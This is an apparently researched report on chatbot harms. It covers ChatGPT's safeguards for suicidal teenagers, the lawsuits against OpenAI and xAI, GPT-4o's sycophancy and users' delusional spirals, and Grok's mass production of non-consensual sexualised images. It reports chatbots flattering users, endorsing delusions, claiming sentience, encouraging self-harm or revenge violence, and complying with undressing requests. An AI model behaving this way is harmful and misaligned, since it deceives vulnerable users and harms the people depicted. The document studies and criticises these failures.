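ChatGPT may also pass his conversation to a different model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. This should produce more careful replies if the system recognises that the conversation is sensitive.

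Other protections apply only if OpenAI knows or suspects that he is 15. If he did not enter his real age, an age-prediction model may estimate it from how long he has had the account, when he is active and what he talks about. An estimate under 18 should automatically switch him to ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced on 18 August. This is the same chatbot with extra settings, instructions and classifiers. It is supposed to limit harmful content, remind teenagers to take breaks, and avoid using romantic language or suggesting that it has feelings. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its automated systems can make mistakes.

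Finally, OpenAI may alert another adult to the danger. Since September 2025, parents with a linked account have been able to receive alerts in a limited set of high-risk situations, and in August 2026 OpenAI said it was adding alerts about eating disorders. Both the parent and the teenager have to opt in, according to Fortune (2026). A teenager who hides his distress at home has an obvious reason not to. Adult users can choose a "Trusted Contact" whom OpenAI may alert in a similar way.

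So if the boy had registered as an adult and never linked a parent's account, he would get a refusal, a hotline number and perhaps a more careful model. Anything more would depend on the age-prediction model classifying him as a minor.

### The October 2026 test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online, published the most thorough outside test of these protections on 7 October 2026. Its testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, ran a set of prompts on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, then repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after ChatGPT for Teens launched, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urges OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safer.

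Some protections held. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and romantic relationships. It generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026). Tom Siegel, who led the research, told NPR that answers in a crisis were generally shorter and had better substance (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

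ChatGPT was worse at getting help for a teenager who needed it. After the launch, it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought necessary. It fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five most severe harms. It also still talked like a friend. When a tester wrote that other friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, the chatbot sympathised and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

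The parental alerts performed worst. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. Age prediction also failed. Accounts that testers had registered as adults never switched to the teen mode over many days, even after a tester said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

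The institute says some protections got worse with the new mode. The new mode gives students a "Show me the answer" button that skips the tutoring in Study mode. Students can also easily leave Study mode during the hours their parents have set for it. OpenAI told Fried that it lets students leave intentionally, because it designed Study Hours to be flexible.

OpenAI's most serious objection is that most of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active, because the link to a parent's account takes several hours to activate. Siegel told NPR that several of the accounts had been linked for longer than this and still produced no alerts.

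The published results can't fully establish which explanation is right. The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history, because only the older accounts produced them. But those accounts also had plenty of time to finish linking. A better test would be to link new accounts, wait a few days, and then start the conversations. The accounts Siegel mentions come close to this and support the institute's inference, but "several" is a small sample. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who sets up alerts because they are worried that night may not have any protection until the next day.

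OpenAI's response about age prediction mostly confirms the result. The company says that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and that a decision can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, users get extra protections, but weaker ones than in the teen mode. Doubting a stated age makes sense when a user claims to be an adult, since a child has a reason to lie, but it makes less sense when a user claims to be 13, because few adults would pretend to be children to get a more restricted chatbot.

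OpenAI says its own larger-scale data shows that under-18s saw more crisis hotline information during the period. That increase could reflect more teenagers in distress or more teenagers using ChatGPT, so it does not show how many necessary referrals ChatGPT missed. The institute's figure is also limited because it depends on testers' judgements about when a referral was necessary.

According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. This is less of a concern here because the verdict was unfavourable. The test gives good evidence that ChatGPT for Teens refuses dangerous requests more reliably than it gets other people to help. OpenAI could answer most of the remaining doubts by publishing how often it sends alerts and how long they take.

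### The families' lawsuits

Other families have also sued OpenAI since the Raines did. In February 2026 a California court brought together twelve suits against the company in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Some concern delusions rather than suicide. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among the first eight cases. Two concern teenagers, aged 16 and 17, and three concern adults aged 23, 26 and 48, whom protections for teenagers would not have covered. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports that a Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's suicide. The coordinated group included 33 suits by 1 December, according to Focal News'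 *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT led his son, unprompted, into dark philosophical conversations, and that it neither ended the chat nor alerted emergency services when his son asked whether he should kill himself. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that Habib had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause. If so, OpenAI could not argue, as it does about Raine, that he was already at risk before he used ChatGPT. Habib died six months after the company reported its improved test scores, but before it announced safety summaries or launched ChatGPT for Teens.

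A central question for the judge, Ethan Schulman, is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside the stricter rules of product liability. The families say OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety and that this is a design defect. The Garcia ruling let similar claims against Character.AI go forward, but a federal ruling from Florida does not bind a California court. Even if OpenAI wins this point, the families could still argue that the company was negligent.

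### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states share lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages, but they filed separately. Including Florida's, nine state courts are now set to consider many of the same claims in parallel.

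The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite replies that encouraged suicide or failed to discourage it, gave dangerous medical advice, or supported users' paranoia. They also accuse OpenAI of making its chatbots sycophantic and human-seeming to make users dependent on them, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some claims, such as those about AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, have little to do with users in distress.

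The states rely largely on consumer-protection law, which usually allows them to seek fines and court orders changing a company's practices. To win a deception claim, a state generally has to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead people. It does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so its task is easier than a family's. But fines would normally go to the state rather than to bereaved parents.

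Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the alleged incidents may have happened before ChatGPT for Teens existed. The states answer that the current version may be no less dangerous. The timing matters because past deception could justify a fine, but an order to change the product makes sense only if its faults remain. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. The cases are at an early stage, and some may never reach a verdict. Meta settled similar claims with nearly every state in August 2026.

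### Evidence that chatbots help people in distress

Lawsuits give a one-sided picture of ChatGPT's effects because any deaths it helps prevent don't lead to lawsuits. Some people tell a chatbot things they would not tell a doctor or parent.

The best evidence of benefit comes from a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. Researchers at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Those who used it improved considerably more. But staff monitored the conversations, and the trial excluded people who were actively suicidal, so we can infer little from it about ChatGPT's effect on someone like Raine.

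Research on general-purpose chatbots has mostly looked at the quality of their answers. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tested how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered questions about suicide. Fortune (2025) reports that they found all three needed "further refinement." Such a study can't show whether people did better or worse after reading the answers.

ChatGPT probably helps some suicidal users and harms others, and current evidence can't show which group is larger. That uncertainty is a reason not to make it end every conversation that mentions suicide, because a person who has just confided in someone for the first time could take that as a rejection. But it doesn't justify tolerating replies that help a person plan a suicide, since refusing to give them takes nothing useful away from anyone.

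### Privacy and alerting others

Alerting another person can help a user at risk more than any reply from the chatbot, but it means that a company reads and reports conversations the user believed were private. In August 2025, OpenAI said that human reviewers look at conversations in which users plan to harm others, and may tell the police if the threat is imminent. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

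A woman suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Two users have also sued the company, alleging that outside companies review millions of private chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Closer monitoring might prevent some complaints about violence, but it would invite more complaints about privacy.

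False alarms make the conflict worse. The imaginary classifier described earlier, which catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, would flag about 9.2 million of 800 million weekly users, about 8 million of them wrongly. If each flag took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers, who would mostly be reading the private conversations of people in no danger. Sending alerts without review would be cheaper, but it would frighten millions of families and could send police to homes where no one is at risk.

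An alert to someone the user has chosen in advance, as with Trusted Contact, avoids much of this problem. But it doesn't help people who have nobody to name or who never expected to need it. The case for default alerts is stronger for children, because their parents are already responsible for them. Some teenagers have good reason to fear a parent's reaction, so a default system would need a way to involve a different adult. OpenAI's present system lets any teenager, including those who most need someone to know, opt out of alerts by not linking an account.

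## GPT-4o and users with delusions

Several adults suing OpenAI say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. Most of the documented cases involve GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. An April 2025 update made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI rolled the update back within days. GPT-4o had already been sycophantic before the update, and it remained so after the rollback.

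### The April 2025 update

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

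The fault came from training, in which OpenAI uses several "reward signals" to score replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had looked good individually but together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

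OpenAI's testing also missed the fault. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had liked it. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because if people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well in any test of what they enjoy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for harm by malicious users, although the people most at risk from this update were not malicious.

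OpenAI voluntarily promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch. Outsiders have little way to check whether it keeps these promises.

### GPT-4o's slow retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested. Some had grown attached to its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI permanently removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) says only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. If a third of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users open ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% is about 300,000 people. The company also says feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2,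 which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

Other companies could still build products on GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service for software developers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates during 2026 for different versions. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o itself leaves the service.

### How agreement feeds on itself

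Training a model on people's ratings makes it somewhat sycophantic even without a bad update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that in such ratings, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. A company can therefore produce a sycophantic model without intending to, which is partly why the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite these cases as evidence about how well developers can control AI.

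A long conversation can make things worse. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his idea about prime numbers is original, and the chatbot calls it intriguing. He takes this as the opinion of something trained on most of mathematics, and returns with a bolder claim. The conversation now contains both his claim and the earlier praise, so more praise is a likely continuation. He takes it as new confirmation, though it mostly reflects what he typed. A friend would eventually get bored or worried, but the chatbot will keep replying for as long as he keeps writing. If it has a memory feature, it may also bring the idea into new conversations.

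### Why good reasoning may not be enough

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this loop. An imaginary user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts with 50% confidence in each. In each round, she voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot then has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the true claim and otherwise pointing to the false one, and tells her about one of them. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. She assumes every report is honest and updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for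 revising a probability in light of evidence.

Each supportive report is 1.5 times as likely if her opinion is true (60% against 40%), so it multiplies her odds by 1.5. After one report, odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, which is 60% confidence. After five in a row they are 7.6 to 1, or 88%. After twelve they are about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure of something that may be false. She won't always get twelve in a row, because she sometimes voices the other opinion and gets support for that instead, but this happens less often as she becomes surer.

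Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Simulated users almost never became 99% sure of a falsehood when the chatbot was impartial, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. The rate was measurably higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and the paper cites an estimate that 50% to 70% of real models' replies are. Two remedies reduced the effect but did not remove it. A chatbot restricted to true facts still misled users by choosing which facts to mention. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic did much better, especially with the most sycophantic chatbots, because constant agreement is easy to notice.

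The "ideal" user in the basic version of the model calculates probabilities correctly, but she mistakes a flatterer for an honest source, and anyone who does that will go wrong. A user who knows the chatbot may flatter her is in much less danger. If she starts out 50% sure of a claim and her expectations about the chatbot are accurate, probability theory guarantees that she will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues reply, reasonably, that even a small rate is dangerous across a billion users. The model also leaves out books, friends and every other way of checking a claim, so it best describes someone who has stopped using them.

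### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from Ontario with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain the number pi. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times analysed the full transcript of what followed. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, Brooks came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. With ChatGPT's encouragement, he sent warnings to experts and government agencies. He asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. He finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real, and he stopped believing it.

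Brooks's conversation began after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update, so the ordinary GPT-4o could mislead him without it. He was sceptical, but he took his doubts to the same chatbot that was misleading him. Chandra and colleagues note that both Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but carried on anyway.

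Gemini may have helped Brooks mainly because he gave it his theory without the earlier ChatGPT conversation. When Hill and Freedman gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of that conversation to continue, both responded much as ChatGPT had. A new conversation with any chatbot might have worked as well.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop on 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The classifiers marked more than 85% of the messages as showing unwavering agreement. So OpenAI had a tool that could have detected the pattern, whether or not the company was using it on live conversations. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. The transcript shows what ChatGPT wrote, but no court has decided whether OpenAI is liable for it.

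### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot implying that it is sentient, and used a language model to label every message. On a test sample, its labels agreed with the human majority 78% of the time, so percentages based on them are approximate.

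The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. They ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on about twice as long after romantic messages as after others. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may prompt more of them.

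Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and one of the 19 participants died by suicide. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in response to 56% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. In response to the 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence in only 17% of cases and encouraged it in between a sixth and a third (the paper gives both figures). One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

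These are severe cases from people who came forward, and the study has no comparison group. Plenty of people who stay well may also get sycophantic replies 70% of the time. The logs are good evidence of what chatbots wrote to people with delusions, but they can't show how often such replies lead to delusions.

### Whether newer models do better

Many of the same researchers turned the logs into a benchmark. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages from 18 users' conversations. Each excerpt ended with a user's message, and the model wrote the next reply, which another model scored for 16 behaviours. The table covers some of these behaviours and gives the percentage of replies that showed each one. A higher number is better only in the last two rows.

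| Behaviour | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | 36.7 | 1.2 | 12.3 | 32.1 | 62.3 |
| Misrepresents itself as sentient | 45.4 | 13.9 | 27.3 | 50.2 | 66.2 |
| Ascribes grand significance | 45.1 | 6.7 | 22.3 | 33.3 | 49.1 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 50.0 | 21.1 | 31.1 | 59.2 | 71.9 |
| Praises or affirms the user | 88.6 | 61.7 | 73.8 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
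| Facilitates violence | 9.3 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 14.9 |
| Discourages self-harm | 30.0 | 70.0 | 47.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| Discourages violence | 7.2 | 51.0 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 20.6 |

OpenAI's models have improved since GPT-4o. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, almost never endorsed a delusion in these tests, though it still praised the user in most replies. OpenAI's progress was not steady, since the older GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions about half as often as GPT-4o. Results for other companies' models were uneven. Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions much more often than GPT-4o had, and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly as often.

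Larger models were not reliably safer. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer also made no clear difference, which is a discouraging sign for OpenAI's plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. One of Alibaba's Qwen models often used its reasoning to justify a harmful reply as role-play or creative writing.

Long conversations still weaken the protections. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before the excerpt, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 41% of the time, up from 30% without them.

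GPT-4o's scores probably understate how badly it behaved in ChatGPT, because the researchers tested a version from November 2024 without ChatGPT's memory or standing instructions. Across the four delusion-related behaviours it scored 50%, against 86% for the chatbots in the original logs. Part of that gap arises because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, and even the same model would probably do better on a second try. It is therefore fairer to compare a new model with GPT-4o's 50% than with the original 86%. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work, but favouritism is unlikely because every company in the table except Anthropic scored badly somewhere. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, which these results do not cover.

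### Do chatbots cause psychosis?

"AI psychosis" is a popular label rather than a diagnosis. Psychosis can include hallucinations and disorganised thought as well as delusions, while many of the reported cases involve only delusions. Even "delusion" may be too strong a word for some cases. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence, and Brooks gave his up when Gemini's answers contradicted it. For such reasons, Moore and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions". Because the label is used loosely, two studies of "AI psychosis" may be counting different things.

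A chatbot could cause psychosis in a healthy person, worsen an illness that has already begun, or simply attract people who are ill. The best clinical evidence so far mostly supports the second possibility. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients seen between December 2022 and April 2026 and found 28 with psychosis linked to chatbot use (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, Psychiatric News, 2026). In 64% of these cases the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and in 21% the delusion was about the chatbot. That leaves at most four patients in whom it might have set off new symptoms.

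Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. AI can evidently be the theme of a delusion without helping to cause it. Similarly, patients a century ago believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them through invisible wires.

Among the patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbots, 61% were in their first episode. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in early psychosis are especially vulnerable because they are looking for an explanation of what is happening to them. This is plausible, and it would mean that an agreeable chatbot offers one at a particularly bad time, just before a doctor could. The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was responsible, because the number of people using chatbots rose several-fold over the same period.

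Some apparently healthy people have developed psychosis while using chatbots, but these cases are hard to interpret. Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) described a woman with no previous psychosis who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also been taking prescribed stimulants and going without sleep, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to estimate how common the problem is in *In Search of AI Psychosis* (August 2025). He asked readers of his blog whether anyone close to them had been affected, and adjusted the roughly 4,000 replies for the number of people each reader probably knew well. He arrived at about 1 person in 10,000 per year on a loose definition, and 1 in 100,000 on a strict one that excluded people with earlier signs of illness. Among a billion users, that would be 100,000 or 10,000 people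 a year.

The Vanderbilt figure is only about 1 patient in 7,700 over 40 months, or very roughly 1 in 26,000 per year, in a group that should be at much higher risk than the general public. But medical records leave out anyone who never sought treatment and any patient whose doctor didn't ask about chatbots. Alexander's method may overcount, since his readers probably know more heavy AI users than most people do, and it also relies on them to diagnose their friends second-hand. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower than either figure.

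About 27 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year from all causes. An extra 1 in 100,000 would be hard to see in national statistics, so the lack of a visible surge is only weak evidence that ChatGPT isn't causing new cases. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure doesn't measure how many cases ChatGPT caused because it includes people who were ill before they started using it.

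Chatbots probably worsen some psychoses and feed false beliefs in some people who are not psychotic. It is unknown whether they often cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. The distinction between worsening and causing psychosis may matter less to the person affected than to researchers, because someone with a mild vulnerability might have kept coping for years without a chatbot that agreed with everything.

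### What protects adults

Most of the new protections for chatbot users apply to children or to people who mention suicide. An adult with grandiose delusions often fits neither group. He may be elated, and a message about saving the internet would not trigger the crisis procedures that New York and California require for companion chatbots. It is also unclear how far those laws cover general-purpose chatbots. The laws require notices that the user is talking to an AI, but these would do little for someone whose delusion is that an AI has become conscious.

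Other laws fit this case just as badly. Illinois bans AI therapy, but Brooks was asking the chatbot about mathematics. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some systems that manipulate people or exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty, if they cause significant harm. A regulator would struggle to apply that ban to a man with no diagnosis and a chatbot that nobody designed to deceive him.

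Moore and colleagues report that in December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 US states demanded that AI companies protect users from "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Their letter is not legally binding, though some of the states now suing OpenAI also accuse it of supporting users' paranoia. Adults therefore rely mainly on how each company trains its model to protect them, and the benchmark results suggest that this protection depends heavily on which chatbot they use.

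OpenAI describes its approach to adult users as "treating adults like adults". There is a good case for this, since adults are entitled to hold strange theories, and most of the people flagged by a company that reported every grandiose conversation would be novelists, believers and enthusiasts. But a model can respect someone's freedom to propose a theory without telling him that it is right. Training a model to give an honest opinion deprives adults of little they have reason to want, and GPT-5.4's results suggest that such training is feasible.

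Moore and colleagues would go further and stop general-purpose chatbots from claiming sentience or expressing romantic or platonic attachment to users. This would deprive some adults of a companion they value, and it could interfere with legitimate fiction. But users can sometimes come to believe the fiction. One of the 19 participants began by writing stories with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

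## Grok and sexual images made without consent

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on X used Grok to turn photographs of other people into sexualised images, mostly of women and sometimes of children. Many victims had done nothing except post a picture. Musk's rocket company SpaceX has since taken over xAI and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence, but people still commonly use the old name.

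### What Grok did on X

Grok has a public account on X that answers users' requests. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that, according to Virginia, Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users in December 2025. Someone could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

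On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The targets included actresses, musicians and ordinary users. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that someone had Grok put a child from a "before-school selfie" in a bikini.

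A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin analysed about 500 posts, and The Guardian reports that nearly three-quarters were requests for images of real women or minors without their consent. Some users probably asked for pictures of themselves or of invented people, but this small study suggests that they were a minority.

### How many images there were

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, which used AI to help analyse a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, and that 101 of these probably showed children. Scaled up to all the images, this gives an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images,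 including 23,338 of children.

Sampling error hardly affects the larger estimate. The smaller one rests on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could matter more. If one adult image in a thousand was wrongly flagged and human reviewers didn't catch the errors, they would account for about 20 of the 101.

The definition of "sexualised" was also broad and included any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. The researchers did not look at users' requests, so they could not tell altered photographs of real people from images of invented ones, or know who had consented. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) overstates the finding by writing of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, because 23,000 is a central estimate and some of the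 images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. However, the estimate leaves out everything people made privately in Grok's app.

Two other counts support the general scale. Conger and colleagues used AI models to check 525,000 images, reviewed a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts were sexualised images of women. The French non-profit AI Forensics reported in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) that 53% of a separate set of over 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire. It judged 81% of those people to be women, which works out at about 43% of all the images.

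### Why Grok differed from a "nudify" app

The students in Almendralejo had to find a nudification app, upload a classmate's picture and share the result elsewhere. They might have given up at any step, or another company might have stopped them. On X, one company owned the image generator, the account that published the picture and the network that spread it. Oregon's attorney general accuses SpaceX of letting its products "create, host, and share" the material, in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026).

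Under this arrangement, the person in the photograph also received a notification of each response, according to Lawfare, so each new image harassed them again. Someone whose picture is altered in a separate app may never find out.

Common ownership should also have made the abuse easier to stop, since xAI could refuse a request, hold back a post or turn the feature off. But the company had reasons to hesitate. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in X's history, though he did not mention the images. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites. Independent reviewers have also given xAI poor grades for safety.

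App stores are another safeguard against nudification apps, but Grok's size may have protected it from removal. Engadget found that Apple and Google had removed similar apps by other developers while leaving Grok and X in their stores, even though both companies' policies prohibit such content.

### The restrictions and how well they worked

On 8 January, X allowed only paying users to generate images with Grok's account. Virginia argues that this "simply made that generation profitable", but Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. About a week later, X said that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikini images, though it still produced some images of women in other close-fitting clothes. The new limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make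 such images in private.

Reuters tested the chatbot after these changes. Its reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues, and Grok made sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. The drop could be due to chance. Grok made such images even when the reporters told it that the person had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeats this finding. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests, so xAI could hardly argue that refusing them was technically impossible.

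In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). This is weaker evidence that the generator was still failing, because the images may have been made before the rules against them. However, Canada's privacy commissioner had also seen no proof by then that the new limits worked, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). None of these tests covers the further restrictions on Grok that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, disclosed in October.

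xAI says it tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that it suspends accounts and informs the police. Virginia alleges in a lawsuit that the protections were deliberately weak. It cites Grok's published standing instructions, which told the model to "assume good intent" and not to take the word "girl" as necessarily meaning a child. If this is accurate, xAI had loosened the model's limits before the misuse began.

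### Getting an image taken down

On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" on X about a sexualised picture of herself. Victims often had to wait for images to be removed. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still on X. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still view it.

Two women have sued over images made by Grok, though few victims could afford to. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January. She alleges that X first told her that fake images of her did not break its rules, then took away her paid subscription after she complained. In October, the British MP Jess Asato, who had campaigned against AI pornography, also sued. Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) reports that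 she wants xAI to delete images of her and prevent Grok from making more.

An earlier experiment suggests that X's response depended on the kind of complaint. In 2024, researchers at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X from accounts they controlled. They reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright violations. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the other 25 in over three weeks. Copyright law gives platforms a strong legal reason to remove images, and victims reporting non-consensual nudity then had no comparable legal backing. The sample was small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

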